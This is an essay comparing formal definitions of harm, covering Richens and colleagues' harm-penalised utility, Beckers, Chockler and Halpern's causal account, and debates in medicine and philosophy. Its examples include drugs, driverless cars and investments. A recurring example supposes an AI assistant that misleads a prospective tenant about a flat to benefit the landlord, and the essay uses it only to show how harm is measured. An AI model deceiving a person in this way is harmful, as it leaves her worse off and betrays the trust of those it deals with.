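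In the letting case no outcome depends on chance, so the sum has one term. Misleading the tenant harms her by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if the default is an honest answer, and by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if the default is no conversation. It does not harm the landlord under either default, and it benefits him by 0.5. His loss from an honest answer counts as a harm only if the default is deception, and an honest answer harms nobody if the default is no conversation.

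An agent usually has to choose before it knows the outcome. Its expected harm, E[h | a], is the average of h over the outcomes that a might produce, weighted by their probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[b | a] − E[h | a] = E[U | a] − E[U | ā]

In words, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. To prove this, let d be the person's utility under the action minus her utility under the default. The benefit is max{0, d} and the harm is max{0, −d}. If d is 0.4, these are 0.4 and 0; if d is −0.2, they are 0 and 0.2. Benefit minus harm is always d, so averaging over all the possibilities gives the theorem.

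An agent that maximises expected utility therefore gives harm no special weight. It will accept more harm to a person whenever it expects even slightly more benefit in return.

### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate this indifference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same, but most people would probably prefer the mild drug.

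To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues assume that three traits occur independently among patients. Half are robust and would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to the mild drug, and 20% are allergic to the risky one.

A patient who takes the mild drug dies only if she is resistant to it and not robust. She would have died without treatment too, so the harm is 0. The risky drug kills every allergic patient, and half of these are robust, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The disease would have killed the other allergic patients anyway, so their deaths add no harm under this formula.

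The mild drug saves patients who are neither robust nor resistant, which gives a benefit of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The risky drug saves those who are neither robust nor allergic, a benefit of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Subtracting each drug's harm leaves 0.3 for both, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%, as the theorem requires.

### Giving harm extra weight

To make an agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from utility:

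V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y)

V is the harm-penalised utility, and λ is the agent's aversion to harm. At λ = 0 the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. At higher values it accepts one more unit of expected harm only if expected benefit rises by at least 1 + λ units. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the risky drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers the mild drug whenever λ is positive.

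The formula covers one person, but an evaluator could extend it to the letting case by adding up both people's utilities and harms. If the default is honesty, the misleading reply scores 1.2 − 0.4λ and the honest one 1.1, so the honest reply scores higher when λ exceeds 0.25. If the default is no conversation, λ has to exceed 0.5. A fixed λ, like extra weight for the badly off, does not amount to a ban on deception.

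Penalising harm differs from the more familiar penalising of risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that follows a normal distribution with mean $100 and standard deviation $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

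An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximises the expected return minus λ times its variance. It never makes the clever trade, although the trade leaves Alice better off whatever the market does. Multiplying the investment scores higher than the trade when λ is small, and cancelling the investment scores higher once λ passes about 0.003. The variance includes market swings that Alice had already accepted, so by cancelling, the assistant gives up her expected profit to remove a risk it did not create. Compared with the default, cancelling causes her an expected harm of about $51, because she loses any return above $80.

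An assistant that penalises expected harm never cancels. It makes the clever trade once λ reaches about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, just as the assistant with no aversion to harm does. Even at λ = 10, when a dollar of harm outweighs ten dollars of benefit, the expected gain is too large for the penalty to change the assistant's choice, and Alice faces a 16% chance of a loss twenty times as large as she would otherwise have had. Anyone who wants a cautious assistant would need to penalise large losses as well as harm.

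### Can an agent avoid harm by looking only at outcomes?

Richens and colleagues prove that no objective that avoids counterfactuals works in every environment, including one that gives deaths from the risky drug a lower score than other deaths.

They call an objective factual if it depends only on the action, the context and the outcome that actually occurs. Expected utility is factual, and so is a reward learned from people's ratings of outcomes. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm, so that the extra harm brings no gain in expected utility. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent can maximise it by taking such an action. Harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful when λ is positive, because switching to the less harmful action would increase it. For every factual objective, some change in how outcomes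 depend on actions makes the objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

The proof constructs environments with identical outcome statistics but different harms. In a medical version, drugs A and B both have an 80% survival rate, and drug B has an expected harm of 0.1. In one environment, everyone whom drug A kills would have lived without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.2. In another, everyone who dies after taking drug A would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. Because the survival rates are the same in both environments, a factual objective must rank the drugs the same way in both. If it ranks drug A at least as high as drug B, it permits needless harm in the first environment. If it ranks drug B higher, it leads to needless harm in the second.

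The theorem requires a default action and at least two others. The best outcome of each action must also be better for the person than the worst outcome of any other. Richens and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. These conditions are fairly mild, and the researchers conclude that the result has "profound consequences" for training safe agents with standard methods.

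The result is correct but narrower than that phrase suggests. It shows that a bad environment exists for each objective, but not that such environments are common. For an agent that maximises the person's expected utility, strict harm can arise only when two actions have exactly equal expected utility, since otherwise the agent would choose the higher one. The theorem does not cover near-ties, which may matter more in practice, as when an agent causes a great deal of harm for a tiny gain.

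A larger problem is that the environments in the proof share all their outcome statistics, so an agent could not work out which one it was in from any amount of data on actions and outcomes, even experimental data. The agent with harm-penalised utility succeeds only because the theorem assumes it knows the true causal model. With only a hospital's survival rates, it would be as unable as any other agent to identify its environment.

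If the records gave causes of death, a factual objective could penalise deaths from allergic reactions and so steer doctors away from the risky drug. It still could not determine how many of the allergic patients would otherwise have survived the disease.

### A drug dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose:

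y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

Here a is the dose, f(a) is a curve that lets the effect level off and then decline, θ₁ and θ₂ are coefficients that vary at random around their averages, and ε is noise. The default is a dose of zero.

A dose of 19.3 mg a day gives the greatest average improvement. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A doctor who chose a dose below 19.3 mg could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the improvement, or by half while giving up 0.2%.

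Although the percentage reduction in harm is large, the harm itself is small. With the parameters in the paper, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points, so removing 90% of that harm would make little difference to patients. Still, the example shows that the last bit of average improvement can account for most of the expected harm, which may matter more for a drug with worse effects.

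This tiny figure depends on assumptions that no trial could confirm. The noise ε cancels out because the model gives each patient the same ε with and without the drug. If the two values of ε were independent, the expected harm would be larger. The calculation also treats the random variation in θ₁ and θ₂ as differences between patients, although in a meta-analysis such variation usually represents differences between trials.

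### What survival rates reveal about harm

Nobody can observe whether a patient who died after taking a drug would have lived without it, because the same patient cannot also go untreated. Researchers can measure survival rates with and without the drug, but not how many patients would die with it and live without it.

Survival rates do limit h, the share of patients who would live if untreated but die if treated. When survival is 50% without treatment and 80% with it, the shares of the four possible kinds of patient are as follows.

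| Without the drug | With the drug | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Dies | h |
| Dies | Lives | 0.3 + h |
| Lives | Lives | 0.5 − h |
| Dies | Dies | 0.2 − h |

The two rows of patients who live without the drug add up to 0.5, and the two rows of patients who die with it add up to 0.2, as they should. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2. In general, if p₀ is the survival rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it,

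max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

The lower limit is above zero only if the drug reduces survival.

The mild drug and the risky drug have the same limits because their survival rates are the same. The harms of 0 and 0.1 came from the three traits and the assumption that they are independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the risky drug's harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0. A randomised trial would give identical results in each case.

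Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a causal model, or a good approximation to one. When neither is available, they suggest using the upper limit on the harm instead, which guarantees that the agent is at least as averse to harm as its designers intended. But the upper limit is 0.2 for both drugs, so the agent would again have no reason to prefer the mild one.

Simulations are an exception because a researcher can run the same simulated patient twice with the same random numbers and change only the treatment. An evaluator could likewise replay a rental conversation with a simulated tenant and swap the misleading reply for an honest one. This measures harm to the simulated tenant exactly, but how well it predicts harm to real tenants depends on how closely the simulation resembles them.

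### Narrowing the range with a second kind of data

Researchers can sometimes learn more by combining a trial with observations of what people do when they choose for themselves. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives an invented example in which 49% of men in a randomised trial survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. The figures for women are almost the same. Based on the trial alone, the drug could harm anywhere from 0% to 21% of men.

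After the drug goes on sale, a survey finds that 70% of men take it, and that 70% of takers and 70% of avoiders survive. So 70% of men survive when they choose for themselves, but only 49% would survive if all of them took the drug. Therefore at least 21% of men survive when they can choose but would die if they had to take the drug. These men are all avoiders, since a man who takes the drug by choice would fare the same if he had to take it. They live without the drug and would die with it, so the harm is at least 0.21. The trial's upper limit is also 0.21, so the harm is exactly 0.21.

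For women, the same reasoning gives a harm of zero. Again 70% take the drug, but only 27% of the takers survive, compared with 70% of the avoiders. A woman whom the drug would save is either a taker who lived (18.9% of women) or an avoider who died (9%), so the benefit is at most 0.279. In the trial, benefit minus harm is also 0.279, so the harm is zero.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, whereas a man faces a serious decision. Doctors looking only at the trial would have treated the two alike. The calculation assumes that the people in the survey resemble those in the trial and that the drug works the same way in both settings. Mueller and Pearl note that clinical experts rarely rely on this, because taking part in a study can itself affect how patients respond. It is also unusual for the data to reduce the range to a single value, as they do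 here. Most combinations of data would only narrow it.

### Should unobservable harm guide decisions?

Medical statisticians disagree about whether doctors should use such calculations. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast two definitions. Counterfactual harm occurs when a treatment leaves a patient worse off than she would have been without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a treatment lowers the expected utility of patients with her known characteristics, an effect that an experiment can measure. The risky drug does counterfactual harm to some patients, but it does no interventionist harm compared with no treatment, because it raises survival from 50% to 80%.

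The theorem about benefits and harms shows that the disagreement is over whether a unit of harm should count for more than a unit of benefit. If they count equally, only the difference between total benefit and total harm matters, and a trial measures that directly. The unobservable overlap affects a decision only when harms count for more. People who give harms more weight often cite the medical maxim "first, do no harm", arguing that killing a patient with a drug is worse than failing to save one from a disease.

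Sarvet and Stensrud object that more people will generally die if policy-makers follow such a rule. Suppose a new version of the risky drug cures 85% of patients and kills the other 15%. On the same assumptions as before, its harm is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. With λ = 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, below the mild drug's 0.8. An agent with this objective would therefore choose the mild drug, and five more patients in every hundred would die than with the new drug.

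A defender can reply that deaths are not all equally bad, and that a doctor may reasonably accept a few more deaths from disease to avoid causing deaths. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that, except in extreme cases, nobody will ever know which patients would have lived untreated, so nobody can directly observe whether the policy prevented any harm. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, also stress that a doctor sees only one of the patient's two possible outcomes, even after treatment, and they consider the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

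Sarvet and Stensrud also doubt that medical ethics supports the extra weight. In practice, a doctor who gives a treatment that trials have found no worse than the alternatives has met the standard of care, even if some patients would have done better without it. When data give only a range for the harm, the doctor also has to choose a decision rule, such as minimising the worst possible regret or maximising the worst possible utility, and different rules can lead to different treatments.

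Mueller and Pearl replied that a counterfactual approach "is vital for effective decision-making policies", and cited their example of the men, in which the trial's average gives no sign of danger. In their *Rejoinder*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reworked that example without counterfactual harm. They split the men by whether they would choose the drug. Of the men who would refuse it, 70% survive without it. The trial's overall survival rate with the drug can be 49% only if none of these men survive with it. Of the men who would take it, 70% survive with it and none would survive without it. The averages within each group therefore show that the drug is dangerous and for whom. A doctor could find out which group a man belongs to by asking whether he would choose the drug.

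Sarvet and Stensrud prove that when both approaches use the same data, they always agree on whether the data establish that any harm occurs. They also show, following Dawid and Senn, that the data determine the exact amount of counterfactual harm only in extreme cases like this one, where everyone in a group would die under one of the options.

The rejoinder answers Mueller and Pearl's example, but the two approaches can agree on whether the data prove some harm and still disagree on how much harm there is or how heavily it should count. With the mild drug and the risky drug, the survival rates do not prove harm under either approach, but most people would want to know which drug kills allergic patients. They prefer the mild drug because they know how each drug works. This supports using counterfactual harm where there is good evidence about mechanisms, and reporting a range where there is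 not.

### Chance, and more than two options

The calculations so far assume that each patient would definitely live or definitely die under each option, even if nobody knows which. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, instead allow outcomes to depend partly on pure chance. They prove that this alone does not change the limits, so the harm from either drug is still between 0 and 0.2.

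Further assumptions about chance can narrow the range. Suppose that every patient has between a 10% and a 90% chance of living, with or without the drug. In this kind of model, a patient's treated and untreated outcomes are independent once everything that influences them is fixed. So if her chance of living is c untreated and t treated, the chance that she would live untreated but die treated is c × (1 − t). The harm is the average of this chance over all patients, and it lies between 0.06 and 0.14 for every mixture of patients that fits the survival rates.

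A drawback of the narrower range is that it rules out by assumption a harm of zero for the mild drug. It also counts bad luck as harm. Suppose a nearly useless drug raises everyone's chance of survival from 50% to 51%. If survival is otherwise pure chance, the share of patients who would live untreated and die treated is 0.5 × 0.49, or about a quarter. Few people would say that this drug harms a quarter of those who take it.

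Having three or more options causes a separate difficulty. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three treatments for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
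| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Regardless of how the groups overlap, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

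This argument depends only on how many patients are harmed, not on how badly. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss, and once the default is fixed it gives every option a single score, so it cannot produce a cycle. But here it oddly favors whichever option is the default. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. The default causes no harm and keeps its 3.5, while the other two lose points for the patients they would make worse off. Under the formula, for any positive λ, a hospital that currently gives no treatment should therefore continue to give none, and a hospital that currently prescribes strong antibiotics to the same kind of patient should continue to prescribe them.

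## Harm, competing causes and the choice of a default

Comparing what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened can lead to odd conclusions about harm, even when chance plays no part. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley singled out two kinds of case as very serious problems for this approach.

Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. On the counterfactual account, the heart attack did not harm him, because he would have been no better off without it. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces a result before another can.

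In the other case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman has harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Bradley thought that rival accounts did no better. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved concepts. That advice is hard to follow for anyone who has to apply a law that refers to harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for its AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. They think Bradley gave up too early, because preemption is an old problem about causation in general and formal theories of causation already deal with it.

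### Causes that get in first

The simplest test of causation asks whether the outcome would have failed to occur but for the event. The heart attack fails this but-for test. Joseph Halpern's definition of actual causation, known as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, runs the same test but allows some other facts to stay as they actually were. An event x, rather than an alternative x′, is an actual cause of outcome o, rather than o′, under three conditions:

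- Both x and o actually occurred.
- Changing x to x′, while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, would produce o′.
- The event x contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it would meet the other two conditions alone.

A causal model of Batman's death needs three equations:

heart stops = heart attack

cannonball kills = cannonball hits AND heart has not stopped

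dead = heart stops OR cannonball kills

If we remove the heart attack and recompute everything, the cannonball kills Batman. But the cannonball didn't actually kill anyone, so the definition lets us hold "cannonball kills" at false. With that held fixed, Batman survives if we remove the heart attack, so the heart attack is an actual cause of his death.

This works only because the model has a variable for which threat killed Batman, so whoever writes the equations has to know how he died. If the only variables were "heart attack", "cannonball hits" and "dead", there would be nothing useful to hold fixed.

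### Harm as causing an outcome below a default

Beckers and colleagues combine actual causation with a default utility d, a level that an outcome must fall below to count as a harm. If u is the person's utility, action x with outcome o harms her when there is an alternative x′ such that:

- u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default; and
- x rather than x′ caused o rather than some o′ with u(o′) > u(o), so the action caused this outcome instead of a better one.

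The action strictly harms her if, in addition,

- u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened under x′, with nothing held fixed. In other words, the alternative would not have been worse still.

If the default is being alive, the heart attack meets all three conditions. The outcome would have been just as bad without the heart attack, but a tie is enough for strict harm.

Batman's keeping the golf clubs meets the causal condition, since Robin would have been better off if Batman had given them to him. If the default is that Robin has no clubs, it does not meet the default condition, so Batman has not harmed him. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received a new set every season, the default would plausibly be that he has clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

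An unpaid tip has the same causal structure. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the natural default is a tip, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the same customer does no harm. The causal equations are the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from the choice of default.

The condition for strict harm matters in the case of an autonomous car that detects a stationary vehicle it is on course to hit in eight seconds. The manufacturer assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so it gave the system only two options, to carry on or to steer into the safety fence. The car steers into the fence and injures Bob, the driver, though less badly than a collision would have. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other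 vehicle, and the default is 1.

The car did not in fact hit the stationary vehicle. If we hold that fixed and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because without the swerve the car would have hit the vehicle and left him with a utility of 0. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have driven round the obstacle. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" as a third option makes the swerve a strict harm. Beckers and colleagues do not decide between Bob and the manufacturer, and say only that the model makes the source of their disagreement precise. Here the source is the list of options, since both sides could accept the same default. This is a problem for auditors, because a manufacturer could avoid findings of strict harm by building cars with fewer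 options, unless the auditor lists the options a car ought to have.

In the letting case, the assistant's misleading reply leaves the tenant with a utility of 0.3, whereas an honest reply would have given her 0.7. The causal condition therefore holds, and the assistant has harmed her if her default is above 0.3, but not if it is exactly 0.3. The misleading reply gives the landlord 0.9, and no other option gives him more, so it cannot harm him under any default. An honest reply harms him if his default is above 0.4.

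To add preemption to the example, suppose that if the assistant had been honest, the landlord would have telephoned the tenant and persuaded her to sign with the same lie. Compared simply with the honest reply, the assistant's lie did her no harm, because she would have ended up in the cold flat anyway. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the evaluator can hold fixed that the landlord did not telephone, and the lie then counts as harming her. Without a provision like this, an assistant could avoid blame for any lie that someone else would have told in its place.

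### A default utility or a default action?

The expected-harm formula of Richens and colleagues compares an action with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that the formula finds no harm when someone causes it by following standard practice. For example, a doctor prescribes a reliable drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The obvious default action is the standard treatment, which the doctor gave. The formula therefore compares the action with itself and gives a harm of zero, even though the doctor plainly harmed the patient.

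Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a baseline and need not be harmless or morally preferable. A drug trial likewise must specify what the drug is compared with, and any drug has zero effect compared with itself. To test whether the treatment was harmful in itself, one should compare it with no treatment, and the harm is then positive. Comparing it with clinical guidelines instead shows whether the doctor fell short of them.

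In an expanded version of their paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) reply that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one, and that their opponents give no systematic rule for choosing it. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Beckers and colleagues, who decline to give a general recipe for choosing a default utility. The doctor example shows that an evaluator can pick a bad default action, but an evaluator can equally pick a bad default utility.

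A default utility extends easily to a forest fire, which has no obvious default action. A default action is easier to test in a simulation, whereas someone who sets the tenant's default utility at 0.5 has to justify that number.

Richens and colleagues handle preemption by leaving out some of the routes by which an action affects the person. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. They do not think this is always right, and give two stories with identical equations to show why. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. The theft seems harmful, but some philosophers judge that the shooting is not. Richens and colleagues therefore count Alice's effect on Eve in the shooting but not in the theft.

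Beckers and colleagues object that this choice of routes gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. But any definition needs a difference outside the equations to separate two cases whose equations are identical. Their own definition could separate the theft from the shooting only by using different defaults, for example by setting Bob's default in the shooting to a painless death.

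### Does actual causation find too much harm?

Richens and colleagues argue that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary but not sufficient for harm. In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

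The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the first sharpshooter did not actually fire, and the definition allows us to hold that fixed. Under that assumption, if the officer attempts the rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. Staying on the bank therefore counts as harming the soldier, based on a sequence of events that could never have occurred.

Beckers and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and discuss a simpler version. An officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone, and one of the soldiers is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever he is told. The victim dies either way. It sounds right to say that giving the order caused the death, but much less plausible to say that withholding it did, even though the causal structure is the same. They note that a common remedy is to add norms about what people should do, but they set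 the problem aside because it affects theories of causation generally. An evaluator who adopts their definition therefore still faces the problem.

A second counterexample also involves the golf clubs. Eve plans to rob Robin but would not dare if he were holding a club. Batman, who knows nothing of this, keeps his clubs, and Eve robs Robin. For Eve to have harmed Robin, the default must now be that nobody robs him. But under that default Batman has harmed him too, since giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. Richens and colleagues say that Batman has still only failed to benefit Robin.

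Beckers and colleagues accept this conclusion. They treat harm as morally neutral, so Batman can harm Robin without deserving blame, just as a forest fire can. This is consistent, but it makes harm very common. By the same reasoning, everyone who could have lent Robin a golf club that day has harmed him. When a person ends up below the default utility, every omission that would have helped them counts as a harm, so the default keeps failures to benefit from counting as harms only for people who end up at or above it.

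The definition can also miss harms. Suppose that Bob has $1, Alice steals $100 through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $100. He ends with $1, so if his default is also $1, nobody has harmed him under the definition. To count the theft as a harm of $100, the evaluator would have to set the default at $101 or more, and higher still for a larger theft. Beckers and colleagues respond that people who call the theft harmful are really expressing blame. That seems too hasty, since a person can think, without blaming anyone, that Alice set Bob back by $100 and Eve made up the loss. The same difficulty would arise if an assistant misled a tenant and a neighbour then lent her a good heater. An evaluator might still want to count what the assistant did as a harm.

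The last complaint is that finding a harm can take a lot of computation, because one may have to try every set of variables that could be held fixed. With 20 variables there are about a million sets, and with 40 about a trillion. Beckers and colleagues agree that the problem is intractable in general, but expect most useful models to be small or easy to simplify. Richens and colleagues doubt this. They note that even their simple model of drug doses allows infinitely many doses and outcomes, while the rival definition assumes finitely many.

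For a conversational AI system, listing the alternatives may be harder than doing the computation. An assistant could have given a huge number of other replies, and at least one would nearly always have served the user better. If all these replies count as alternatives, the causal condition rarely rules anything out, so whether there was harm depends almost entirely on the default.

### From whether to how much

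Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which they revised in 2026, turn the definition into a number. When x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, the harm is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

and the harm of the action is the largest such value over all the alternatives. Taking the smaller of d and u(o′) means that nobody is charged for failing to achieve the impossible. If the customary tip is $20 but Alice has only $5 on her, leaving all of it does the waiter no harm. If each dollar is worth 0.01 to him, leaving $1 harms him by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

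The tenant's harm rises from 0 at a default of 0.3 to 0.2 at 0.5 and 0.4 at 0.7. It stays at 0.4 for any higher default, because no available reply would have left her with more than 0.7. The formula gives a harm of 0.5 for Bob in the autonomous car, although the car took the better of its two options. The formula of Richens and colleagues, with "carry on" as the default, would give no harm and a benefit of 0.5.

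The two approaches also give different harm rates for the mild drug and the risky drug. Richens and colleagues find that the mild drug harms 0% of patients and the risky drug 10%. Beckers and colleagues, who take being cured as the default, get 16% and 20%.

The risky drug kills 20% of patients, including some whom the disease would have killed anyway, as in the earlier example of the heart attack and the cannonball. The mild drug does nothing for some of the patients who take it, also 20%, and they die. Four-fifths of these, or 16% of all patients who take the mild drug (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), would have lived if they had taken the risky drug instead. The rest would have died under every option, so the doctor's choice did not harm them.

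Richens and colleagues object that this approach measures each treatment against the best option for each patient in hindsight. Doctors would normally say that a drug was less effective than another for some patients, and would call it harmful only if it was worse than no treatment. If the risky drug did not exist, the mild drug would harm nobody under either approach, because the patients it fails would have died untreated. Inventing the risky drug therefore makes the mild one harmful to 16% of patients. That might be a reasonable way to judge a doctor's choice between the two, but it is strange for a drug's harmfulness to depend on whether another drug exists.

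Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. Someone who wanted only to minimise harm would prefer this to giving the risky drug. But Richens and colleagues maximise harm-penalised utility, under which no treatment scores 0.5 and beats the risky drug only if λ, the aversion to harm, is greater than 3. If being cured is the default instead, withholding treatment harms 46% of patients, which is the 50% whom the disease would kill minus the 4% whom neither drug could save.

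Changing the default can also reverse a choice under uncertainty. A patient can take a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that cures her, with a utility of 1, but carries, say, a 10% risk of death. If her default is full health, the medicine has an expected harm of 0.45 and the operation 0.05. If she has grown used to life on the medicine and her default is 0.5, the medicine's expected harm falls to zero and the operation's is still 0.05. Minimising harm now favours the medicine, although the operation has the higher expected utility, at 0.9. Beckers and colleagues see this as a virtue because it captures the idea that one should not gamble when a good enough result is guaranteed.

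Beckers and colleagues also adjust probabilities to match how people react to risk. In their example, one trip in a million is fatal in driverless cars that drive at the speed limit, and cars that keep to 80% of the limit have half as many fatal accidents. Expected harm is lower with the slower cars, but most people want the faster ones. Beckers and colleagues reproduce this preference by giving the tiny probability of death a weight of zero. A measure of harm that leaves out deaths because buyers ignore them is of little use to a regulator, though it may describe buyers well. They concede that policy-makers must weigh how people treat small risks against how they should treat them.

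Beckers and colleagues drop the assumption that benefit begins where harm ends. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring gifts worth $15 to $20, a cheaper gift is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. This fits ordinary speech, but the theorem that benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility no longer holds.

### What philosophers have said in reply

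Some philosophers deny that Bradley's cases refute the counterfactual account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, considers Bradley's full golf club story, in which the Joker talks Batman into keeping the clubs. Hanna argues that the Joker harms Robin by depriving him of a benefit. Since the Joker does this only through Batman's change of mind, Hanna concludes that the change of mind must harm Robin too, if only a little. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they tend to moralise harm, and are more willing to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong.

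Hanna also points out that, on this account, not every missed chance to help is a harm. If Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, then without that decision he might never have considered it, and Robin would still have no Batmobile. This reply works well for some omissions, but it depends on judging which alternative is closest to what actually happened. In a causal model, the modeller specifies the alternative, so that judgment isn't needed.

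Other proposals change which alternatives count. Immerman's account, which *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) examines, compares the victim's position with how she would have fared if the agent had done nothing to her. It can therefore count an act as harmful even when the agent would otherwise have done something worse. For example, the Joker harms Batman by spraying tear gas in one of his eyes, even if he would otherwise have sprayed both. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* holds that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for someone, and that only the alternatives relevant to those questions matter. Both proposals resemble the choice of a default, but they are meant to derive the baseline from the situation instead of leaving it to the evaluator.

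*The Real Problem with Counterfactual Accounts of Harm* raises the more radical objection that, in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. A structural causal model always gives an answer, or at least a probability, but only because its author has written equations that settle the matter. In the letting case, the tenant "would have taken another flat" at a utility of 0.7 because the example stipulates it. A real tenant might have rented somewhere better or worse.

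### Is dependence on a default a feature?

Both groups present their dependence on a default as an advantage. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. People disagree about whether this is a harm, and the definition treats this as a disagreement about which default is right. Richens and colleagues say that asking whether an act was harmful without giving a baseline is like asking whether a treatment was effective without saying what it is being compared with.

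Alastair Norcross has defended a similar view in philosophy, that an act is harmful only relative to some alternative. *Some Acts Really Harm* argues against him that moral theorists can still classify some acts as harms without qualification. Carlson thinks the main difficulty with the counterfactual account is that harm and benefit, as it defines them, could not matter to prudence and morality in the way they should, and he argues that appeals to context or contrast do not remove this difficulty. If a victim has been harmed relative to one baseline but not another, she may reasonably ask which baseline determines whether she has a complaint.

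The claim that dependence on a default is a feature is partly right. People can more easily argue about whether a customer wronged a waiter once they see that they disagree about whether waiters can expect tips. Some of these expectations can be studied. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between the same gambles depending on whether the setting had high or low stakes, and suggest that the setting may have changed their default. However, such experiments reveal what people expect, and a tenant in a city full of dishonest letting agents may expect to be lied to, which should not make lying to her harmless.

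The flexibility becomes a fault when someone chooses the default after seeing which verdict it produces. Beckers and colleagues come close to this in an example about organ donation. A hospital could kill Billy, who is healthy, and use his organs to save five patients who will otherwise die. The paper's default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, and it concludes that leaving Billy alone harms nobody. Read literally, however, this default implies that leaving Billy alone harms all five patients, because they die, which is worse than their current state, and the operation would have saved them. The intended conclusion requires a default in which the patients are already going to die.

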